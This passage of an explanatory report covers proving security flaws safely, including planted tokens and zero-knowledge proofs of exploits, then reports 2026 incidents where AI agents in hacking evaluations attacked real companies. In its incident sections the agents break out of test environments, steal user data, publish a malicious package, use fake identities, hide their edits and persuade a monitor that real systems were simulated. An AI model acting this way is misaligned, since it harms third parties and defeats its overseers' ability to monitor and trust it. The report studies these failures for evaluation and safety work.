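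Even if the search box is sound, the agent might guess the token (with probability *g*), find a leaked copy of it (*l*) or reach it by another route (*r*). When these chances are small and the agent would retrieve the token 99 times in 100 if the flaw were real, the likelihood ratio is roughly

$$\frac{0.99}{g+l+r}.$$

Suppose the token is a six-digit number and the agent has a thousand guesses, so *g* is 0.001. If *l* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.02, the ratio is about 32. Using 32 random characters instead makes *g* practically zero but raises the ratio only to 33, because *g* was already much smaller than *l* and *r*. If the clinic also creates the token an hour before the test and stores it nowhere else, *l* might fall to 0.0001, which would raise the ratio to 49.

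The agent might have found the token by another route, such as a backup file left on the web server. Outsiders could then read patients' records, as the agent claimed, but the clinic would repair the search box and leave the backup where it was. To prevent this, the agent should hand in the exact request that returned the token. Staff can then change the token, as with the planted patient's name, and see whether the same request returns the new one.

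The clinic should also put the token in the real patient table, under the same permissions as the other records, because a token in a separate test table proves access only to that table. A careless request might then return real patients' records along with the token. Producing the token doesn't show that the agent took nothing else, since an agent that copied the entire table would have it too.

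Reading a token doesn't prove that an intruder could change anything. To test whether one could, the owner can plant an empty field and give the agent a random word to write in it.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Copies and tokens reduce the damage a test can do, but the audience usually still sees the attack. This is a problem when the audience includes the public, or a company that might ignore the report or refuse to pay for it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues first described such proofs in 1989, according to *Understanding Smart Contracts* (2021).

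*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, gives a protocol by Schnorr as a simple example. In a version with very small numbers, the prover's secret is 7, and everyone knows that 2 raised to the secret power leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Anyone could find the 7 by trial and error here, but no ordinary computer can do so in practice when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

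1. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and keeps it private. It sends the remainder of 2⁵ divided by 23, which is 9.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The prover multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its private number, which gives 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. It sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 4. (It uses 11 because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)
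4. The verifier checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 16, so it accepts.

A prover who knows the secret always passes. This property is called completeness.

Soundness means that a cheat, someone who doesn't know the secret, almost never passes. A cheat can prepare an opening number that works for one challenge but not for two, because anyone able to answer two different challenges to the same opening number could calculate the secret from the answers. A cheat therefore passes one time in 11 here, and practically never when there are enough possible challenges.

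To see why the verifier learns nothing else, suppose it picks the challenge 3 and the answer 4, then works backwards to the opening number, 9. This gives it a valid record of a conversation without meeting the prover. As long as the verifier chooses its challenges at random, a real conversation looks just like one it could have made up, so the verifier can't learn anything about the secret from it except that the prover knows it.

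### Turning an exploit into a statement

For an exploit, the secret is an input, and the statement to be proved is roughly "I know an input that makes this program do something it must never do". *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that produces such statements from ordinary programs.

The two parties first agree on the program and the kind of flaw, such as writing outside the memory the program has reserved. The tool translates the program into instructions for a very simple imaginary processor. The prover runs these instructions on the secret exploit and records the processor's state after every step. The tool also produces a huge fixed set of additions and multiplications to check that each step in the record follows from the one before, that whatever the program reads from memory is what it last wrote there, and that the agreed flaw occurs. The prover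 then shows in zero knowledge that it has a record that passes these checks.

Leaks of private data are harder to express, because a program that handles a secret doesn't necessarily reveal it. Many tools warn that a program may leak, but a proof has to show that it does. Cuéllar and colleagues attached labels to data as it moved through the program and counted a leak only when one customer's data certainly reached another customer's connection. This method misses some real leaks but shouldn't report false ones.

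They tested the tool on old versions of three programs with known flaws. In OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, they proved that the Heartbleed flaw was present. Heartbleed let a stranger ask a server to repeat a short message and also get back whatever lay next to it in memory.

| Program and flaw | Steps in the run | Multiplications to check | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
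| GRIT, an image converter: writes past its reserved memory | 5,000 | 27 million | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool: writes past its reserved memory | 79,000 | 673 million | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL: leaks another user's password | 1.3 million | 17 billion | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

These times are from a machine with 128 processor cores. The verifier also had to take part throughout, so the prover would have to repeat the exchange with each new verifier.

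An earlier project worked on compiled programs without their source code. In *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020), the security firm Trail of Bits announced it as a four-year effort with Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* (2021), a set of slides from the project, reported that the project could prove a 12,000-step exploit in about seven minutes. The exploits came from a capture-the-flag exercise for a small processor.

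### Google's hidden quantum attack

Those demonstrations all proved flaws that were already public. In March 2026 Google and its partners used a zero-knowledge proof to disclose a new attack. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with far fewer resources than previously estimated. The paper withholds the circuits, the sequences of quantum operations that would carry out the attack. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain that they didn't want to show attackers how to do it, but that an unsupported estimate could itself damage confidence in the currencies.

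Google used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove the result of running almost any program. Producing the proof takes a lot of computing, but the proof is short, and *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) says a verifier can check one in milliseconds. Google can therefore publish one proof for everybody, which Cuéllar and colleagues could not do with theirs.

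Google's program took the secret circuit as its input, counted the circuit's resources and tested it on 9,024 cases. One of the two published proofs states that the circuit needs at most 1,175 qubits (units of quantum memory) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the expensive operations that largely determine its running time. The circuit only has to perform the attack's most costly step correctly on most inputs. If it failed on more than 1 per cent of them, its chance of passing every test would be at most

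$$0.99^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}.$$

This formula also gave the clinic's sample of 59 records, but a 5 per cent risk of error would be far too high here. Google's program derives the test cases from the circuit itself so that the prover can't pick easy ones. But a cheat could keep making small changes to a faulty circuit until the test cases missed the fault, which would take about 20 tries at a 5 per cent risk.

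The proof supports only part of the headline claim. The resources needed for the whole attack follow from the proved step by simple arithmetic, but the estimate that the attack would take only minutes depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built.

### How Trail of Bits forged a better proof

Two weeks later, the firm that had begun the 2020 project beat Google's figures without inventing a better attack. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presents a proof, valid under Google's original checker, that a circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit actually performed almost 6 million of them.

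The forgery relied on two mistakes in Google's program. The program didn't check that each operation had a valid code number, and certain invalid numbers made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output, which made it possible to erase a qubit in a way that no quantum computer could. The cryptography correctly proved that the program had accepted the circuit, but the program should have rejected it. Google corrected its program and issued new proofs, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected.

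The software that a proof relies on can also fail. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six zero-knowledge virtual machines in *Arguzz* and found eleven bugs in three of them. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) cites a case from September 2026 in which a forged withdrawal took about $1.9 million from the payment protocol Payy. Payy's statement of what to prove was correct, but the proof software it relied on had a bug. Trail of Bits says such proofs redistribute trust instead of eliminating it. Instead of trusting Google's quantum physicists, a reader has to trust Google's programmers and those of several other organizations.

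### What the owner still doesn't know

A zero-knowledge proof of an exploit is also a proof on a copy, so it has most of the same matching problems. Cuéllar and colleagues' tool imitates the operating system and lets the prover choose how the program arranges its memory, within limits the verifier can check. Their GRIT and FFmpeg proofs show that the programs write to memory where they shouldn't, which is much weaker than proving that an attacker could take over a computer. A similar proof about the clinic's search software wouldn't show that the clinic uses the flawed version.

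Smart contracts are the best case for this kind of proof because the real program and its data are public. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) argues that a proof built on Ethereum's exact rules guarantees the exploit would work if replayed on the real chain. That should hold as long as balances and prices haven't changed since the copy was made. RISC Zero's *Revolutionizing DeFi Security* promotes a tool for this purpose, aimed at researchers who fear a company will take their report and not pay.

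The larger limitation is that the proof doesn't show the owner what to repair. The Heartbleed proof gives no direct sign of which check is missing, or even that the repeated messages are involved. Cuéllar and colleagues designed it that way to keep useful details from attackers, but this would also have kept them from OpenSSL's developers. Trail of Bits therefore argues that a proof can show that a repair is urgent but can't replace eventual disclosure. At the clinic, a zero-knowledge proof would be a waste of effort because the managers are the audience and need the details anyway.

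Secrecy may not last long either. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves, but the statement itself can be informative. Cuéllar and colleagues' statements reveal the type of flaw and a limit on the number of steps needed to trigger it. Google's statement showed every specialist what was achievable. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published in June 2026, gave full circuits with about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. By September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), an open competition, had a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates, fewer of both than Google's hidden circuit. The field was moving quickly, so others might have got there anyway, but Schrottenloher had Google's outline and figures to aim at.

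| Method | Claim it supports | Harm it risks | Trust it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The exploit works on a system with this program, data and settings | Very little, if the copy holds no private data and has no connection to the live system | The copy matches the live system wherever the exploit depends on it |
| Planted token | The agent obtained a secret from the place where the owner put it | The agent enters the live system and may read or disrupt other things there | Nobody could guess the token, find it elsewhere or reach it by another route |
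| Zero-knowledge proof | The prover knows an input that triggers a defined flaw in a defined program | The proof doesn't touch the live system, but news that an attack exists may help others find it | The statement describes the real program correctly, and the proof software has no bug that a cheat could use |

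## How AI agents behaved when told to prove a capability

Testing an agent on a copy of a system protects outsiders only if the agent attacks the copy. In 2026, several AI models were given capture-the-flag exercises in which they had to prove they could retrieve a secret. They left the simulated systems they were supposed to attack and targeted real ones. None of the organisations they reached had agreed to take part.

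Anthropic began looking for such cases among its own models in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. A fourth came to light in August, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers all four. By then the company had searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

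One outside firm, Irregular, supplied all the exercises. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Nobody told the models which systems were in scope or where they could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person in the conversation to answer questions.

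### What each model did

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions against the simulated application, it still hadn't found the name, so it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded every user's email address, read users' data and chat histories, and deleted an account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded. The model attacked the same company in three other runs.

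In the formula's terms, what Opus 4.7 took had a high impact but was worth zero as evidence, because the flag was on the simulated system. The model was trying to work out which of 433 real users was the answer.

Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a different fictional company. It found a document showing that someone there regularly installed a package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait. Anthropic isn't sure whether this was the intended solution but finds it plausible. But on the real PyPI, anyone could install the package.

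Mythos 5 spent most of the session trying to get an account it could use to publish a package on PyPI, and even looked for money to pay for a phone number. After it published the package, 15 outside systems ran the code, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

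An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the test software automatically shut it down. The model went looking for the machine, reached the internet and ran experiments to test whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then assumed nearby systems were other competitors' targets and broke into one, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control program. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

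The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, saw that the exercise was now impossible, and entered a command to end it. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software running the test. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for a way to the target. The search led it to a machine belonging to a third party. It found a password there and took control of the machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model had used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process.

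### The July and September accounts

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew about to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs the model and carries out its commands. Anthropic had told the models they were offline, which gave them some reason to think that anything they reached was part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) added two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In its September assessment, Anthropic calls these biased reasoning and recklessness. It also concedes that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because its only evidence was the models' own statements.

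The main evidence of bias comes from showing a model its own observations out of context. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the replies that the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the replies to be real. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated about 1 per cent of them as signs of the real internet and had attributed 72 per cent to the simulation. For the internal research model, over the period when it was deliberating, the share of replies treated as real was 66 per cent out of context and 31 per cent during the run.

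Some of that gap could be reasonable. The model knew it had been working in a simulation, and a good simulation produces realistic replies, so a realistic reply is weak evidence either way. But this doesn't explain how Mythos 5's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88 per cent of the time. By the time it published the package, after seeing much more of the real internet, it hardly ever did. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, doing so in 27 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent for an ordinary question.

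The September work also weakened the most reassuring part of Anthropic's July account, which was that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. The researchers reran the model from that point many times, for up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in 5.5 per cent of the replays. The model might still have stopped eventually if each action gave it a fresh chance to reconsider, but Anthropic doesn't know whether those chances are independent.

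METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to Anthropic's records and staff. The first agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend it, and METR had published no findings on the incidents by early December. A METR team published a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it was based solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. The fullest account of the incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them.

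### Whether the target was real and whether the attack was allowed

These models could have been stopped by believing either that the target was real or that they had no permission to attack it. Anthropic tried to separate the effects of these two beliefs in an experiment on Opus 4.7. The researchers took parts of the incident record, edited what the model saw, had it continue from there many times, and counted how often it acted against the real company.

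| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to get past a login, or scanned | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

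The percentages are all consistent with 48 samples per condition. If there were 48, the registration record changed the outcome of one sample, while the notice denying access changed the outcome of 22.

More evidence that the company was real made no difference because Opus 4.7 had already recognised this, and said so in 89 per cent of its answers to a direct question. In 75 per cent of its answers to another question, it claimed to be authorised to access the system, on the grounds that the company was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. When Anthropic then asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. It could work out that it had no permission, but it raised this unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

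The model was unsure of its own account. When it had to assign probabilities to what the system was, it gave an average of 47 per cent to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, and 25 per cent to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A one in four chance of attacking an unconnected company is a strong reason to ask first, but the model had nobody to ask.

An AI agent's behaviour can depend on being told that a target is real, as well as on having permission. Researchers changed Mythos 5's surroundings just before it committed to its plan. Realistic details, such as genuine-looking security certificates, raised the share of samples that mentioned the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still carried on at about the same rate, in roughly 45 per cent of samples. When the output included a line stating outright that the host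 was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route. In 22 per cent of those samples, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

The internal research model's behavior depended even more on whether it thought the situation was real. It backed off in every replay where the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none where they wrote that the internet was simulated.

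These results fit together if agents treat the belief that everything is simulated as permission to act, because a simulation has no real owner whose consent they would need. Mythos 5 and the internal research model relied on that belief, so only directly contradicting it stopped them reliably. Opus 4.7 relied on an agreement it had imagined with a real company, so proof that the company existed did not undermine its justification.

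This also helps explain a change in how Anthropic wants evaluators to write prompts. In August it advised them to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If the machine is misconfigured, such a claim can be false, and the model may then infer that whatever it has reached is fake. An instruction still applies if the model finds that it has internet access.

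An instruction can become less effective during a long run, though. Shortly before harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a message into Mythos 5's record stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message was the last thing the model had seen, the model stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped 55 per cent of the time, and with three turns, 40 per cent. Without the message, it never stopped. The researchers saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model, so the 0 per cent in the table probably shows the effect of a prohibition the model had just read, and one read 30 hours earlier might be much less effective.

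### Exercises with no permitted solution

In three of the four incidents, the trouble started when a model couldn't complete its exercise as intended. The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 had both lost their targets, and Opus 4.7 had spent nearly the whole run failing to get in. Each model should have reported that it had not proved its capability. Opus 4.6 tried to end its run that way, but the software prevented it.

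Anthropic tested what a working exit would have done for the internal research model by replaying the run with an added instruction. It let the model end the task without penalty, using a command and a valid reason, if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. In replays that began when the model found its target gone, it always quit within four turns. In replays that began later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. An exit seems to work best before the agent has put effort into an alternative.

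To measure how common such behaviour is, Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Another AI system simulated the environment. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. A related test used ordinary software and data jobs that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

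| Model | Severe harm in the flag exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 as more likely to do so. The newest models did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But on the flag exercise, they did no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs.

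Anthropic warns against taking these rates at face value. The auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks without making clear what is permitted. The exact ranking of the models may also depend on details of how the auditor works.

The evidence is hardest to interpret because the models were right about their surroundings. In every run in which a model did severe harm, it had said it believed something was fake. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. An agent that attacks a company it has correctly identified as fake has harmed nobody, and its conduct might be weak evidence of what it would do to a real one.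 But Mythos 5 had also wrongly judged the real internet to be fake. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one.

Training can also teach a model to accept failure. Anthropic has exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts this without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and one without. It released the second, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because of weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. Anthropic now calls this decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning,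 the resulting version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

### The UK incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident a few days before Anthropic published its first account. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These were not independent events, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left in public.

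In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. After somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A tester who does this destroys the record that the owner needs. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

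AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. A false claim that they were offline, which may have misled Anthropic's models, is therefore less likely to explain their behavior. But AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and it calls its evidence on this mixed.

AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed. Out-Law, a legal news service, gives three of them: AISI had disabled some of the developers' safeguards, it had deliberately provided internet access, and nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI had not thought that models with safety training clearly needed explicit prohibitions. Its shorter public account also lists the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and the lack of real-time monitoring of the tests.

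Mistakes in the prompt also led agents in a number of runs to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within its intended scope. This resembles the lost targets in Anthropic's incidents, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. That belief can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

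Anthropic now asks evaluators to check that a challenge is solvable before they run it. It also asks them to have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, and to tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. This permits the model to try but asks it to take only the minimal sufficient action.

### Minimality as an excuse

The internal research model considered whether it could take over some exposed cloud infrastructure. According to Anthropic, it reasoned that doing so was harmless and reversible, that it would otherwise get no flag, and that "a careful, minimal, documented use" was defensible. It reasoned this way during the original run, before any researcher had asked it to justify itself.

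The clinic would welcome such reasoning from its own agent because it hired that agent. Minimal sufficient action means taking the *permitted* action with the least impact. The model instead looked for the least impact among all the actions it could reach, then gave that low impact as a reason to think it had permission.

The weak premise is that the alternative was to return without a flag. That was true, but it only counts in favour of the action if returning without a flag is unacceptable. The necessity rules of security testing have the same weakness outside their original setting, because an agent that refuses to fail will always judge its next step necessary. CISA's rule avoids this problem because it also bans some actions and sets a scope.

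An agent that mistakes a stranger's system for part of the exercise will think that it has permission to enter and that entering harms nobody, so neither judgement can be trusted. Elsewhere in the run, the internal research model went well beyond minimal action by leaving a remote-control program on a real organisation's system.

Anthropic also examined this reasoning with a tool that briefly describes a model's internal activity in words. According to the tool's output, the model was building towards a final justification for an offensive action and describing the exploit euphemistically. This suggests rationalisation, but the tool can produce false descriptions. It might also be describing the text itself, which was an argument for going ahead whether or not the model was sincere.

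Mythos 5 used a similar argument about a smaller step. Researchers paused its run and asked how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. It added that registering a throwaway account was not the harmful act itself and that its code would only gather information. This argument would excuse almost any long attack, because the steps look harmless one at a time. In cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some risk and was then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions 7 per cent of the time.

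Such reasoning can also persuade an overseer. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

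The experiment on Opus 4.7 may show the same tendency in actions. The notice denying access reduced the number of samples in which the model made changes, ran scans or tried to get past a login by nine-tenths, but the number in which it only read fell by a little more than half. Much of this reading was mild, such as browsing public pages. Still, when clearly refused access, the model seems to have given up the more intrusive actions more readily than it stopped altogether.

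Minimality still has value without permission. A trespasser who reads one file does less harm than one who copies them all, and the Dutch court that fined Krol might have treated him more leniently if he had printed nothing. Portugal's law even protects some researchers who test without the owner's consent, but the legislature decided when restraint could replace consent, and an agent can't make that decision for itself in the middle of a task.

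Smaller cases show more clearly that an action can have little impact and still lack permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the four break-ins.

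In one case, Claude sought vote counts from the US state of Georgia. The figures were public totals, but the dashboard's data is normally sold for a fee. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that the model requested a token that let it query the dashboard without paying, and that it neither saw nor changed any voter's registration record. On the clinic's scale, Claude's action would score below reading a planted record, but Claude had no authority to waive the fee.

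*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that during these tests, Claude submitted an invented tip to the police. Police officers may have to read a false tip and decide whether to act on it, and the model had no way of knowing how much of their time that would take. A count of records would also make such a tip look close to harmless, because it is only one form submission.

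## Judging whether an agent did only what was needed

An agent asked to prove a danger can stop too early, before the audience has reason to accept the claim. It can also take actions that the proof didn't need or that the owner didn't permit. Claude Opus 4.7 made both errors in one run when it downloaded a real company's user data without finding the flag.

A score that counts only successes can't detect an agent that does too much. Suppose the clinic compares two agents over many runs. The careful one proves its claim in 60 per cent of runs and never does harm. The bolder one succeeds in 75 per cent but causes harm in 20 per cent, for instance by opening patients' files. If each success earns one point and each harmful run loses *c* points, the careful agent averages 0.60 and the bolder one 0.75 − 0.20*c*. The careful agent ranks higher when

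$$c > \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{0.20} = 0.75.$$

The clinic would prefer the bolder agent only if it thought that harming its patients mattered less than completing one more test. The threshold depends on how often harm occurs. If the bolder agent did harm in only 1 per cent of runs, *c* would have to exceed 15 for the clinic to prefer the more cautious agent.

The same arithmetic applies to a real experiment. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 testers by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. The testers spent eight hours attacking identical test networks and earned 1 to 8 points for each finding. Actions against out-of-scope targets were counted separately. Testers with AI averaged 66 points, compared with 27 for those without. But 15 of the 20 testers with AI went out of scope, a total of 505 times, while 2 of the 20 without AI did so a total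 of 8 times. Deducting about 1.6 points for each out-of-scope action would put the group without AI ahead.

That figure depends heavily on four people, who made 87 per cent of the AI group's out-of-scope attempts. With medians instead of averages, the deduction would have to be about 8 points. The same AI agent working alone scored 76 and went out of scope 73 times.

### What the agent knew and what happened

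Suppose the clinic has planted a fake record, and its rules allow the agent to open one real record if nothing less intrusive would prove the claim. The agent wrongly believes there is no fake record, so it opens a real one.

Judged by the outcome, the agent did too much. Its action had an impact of 50 on the clinic's scale when 5 would have been enough, and the patient lost some privacy regardless of what the agent believed.

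Whether the agent chose well, given what it knew, depends on why it was wrong. If the security manager had told it that there was no planted record, it made the right choice and the manager made the mistake. If it had overlooked the planted patient's name in its instructions, it was careless. It may also have been unsure and failed to ask. Suppose it put the chance of a planted record at 10 per cent, asking meant a loss of 2, and finding out about a planted record would have avoided a loss of 45. Asking would then have avoided a loss of 4.5 on average, so it should have asked. Only an agent that put the chance below about 4 per cent could reasonably have gone ahead without asking.

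The two judgments can also differ the other way. An agent that means to open a stranger's file might happen to open the planted patient's file instead. This harms nobody, but the clinic shouldn't hire the agent again.

The clinic needs to judge by what happened when it decides what it owes the patient. But its decision about which agent to trust should depend on what each agent knew when it acted, because an agent that got lucky once may not get lucky again. This is also fairer to an agent whose target returned false evidence, since its extra requests look pointless only in hindsight.

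It is hard to find out what the agent knew. Its own account may be self-serving, so a judge should ask what the available evidence supported, as Anthropic did when it showed copies of a model the same replies out of context. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends also recording the agent's reasoning, which can reveal unsafe conduct even when no harm results. But Anthropic's monitor became far more lenient when it could read the agent's reasoning, so a judge should probably grade the actions first.

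### Scoring findings and safety separately

Ho's small Stanford project gave each run separate scores for findings and safety. Its four models tested the mock business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Each had 30 minutes and written rules of engagement. Another AI model compared the agent's report with a list of known flaws, while a program checked every 20 seconds whether the system still worked normally. At the plant, this included checking that chemical levels were safe.

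| Model | Plant flaws found, of 10 | Checks passed | Unsafe changes | Risk-management score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 8 | 17% | 1 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |

A single score would have hidden part of the result in every row. A score based only on findings would put Claude Haiku first, even though the plant failed most of its checks during the run. Two models that found almost nothing would be among the winners if only safety counted.

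The last column is 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is a weighted total of recorded harms. Ho chose the weights by hand and says they need calibrating. The scores imply that one unsafe change to a water plant added 0.2 to *L*, roughly as much as exposing a single personal record did on the website. Runs with no recorded exposure or unsafe change still had an *L* of 0.45. The formula also barely distinguishes between very harmful runs. The two models that exposed thousands of records scored 0.0002 and 0.0008, though one exposed nearly five times as many as the other.

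Ho attributed 75 per cent of the variation in safety scores to differences between models and 22 per cent to how particular models fared in particular settings. Because each model had only one run in each setting, the 22 per cent also includes chance differences between runs.

### AI models as judges of conduct

Programs can count exposed records, but for many rules, someone has to read what the agent did. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could do this reading. They divided the criteria for a good penetration test into a tree of smaller requirements, ending in yes-or-no questions such as whether the agent left a certain machine alone. The questions covered whether the agent reached its objectives, how discreetly it worked and how thorough it was.

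An agent running on GPT-4.1 attacked a practice network of five deliberately vulnerable Windows machines, trying to gain administrator rights over one of its domains. Thirteen AI models then graded three of its runs, which averaged 138 tool calls. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of human experts using the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random answers scored 0.49.

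| Judge | All questions | Objectives | Operational security | Thoroughness and technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
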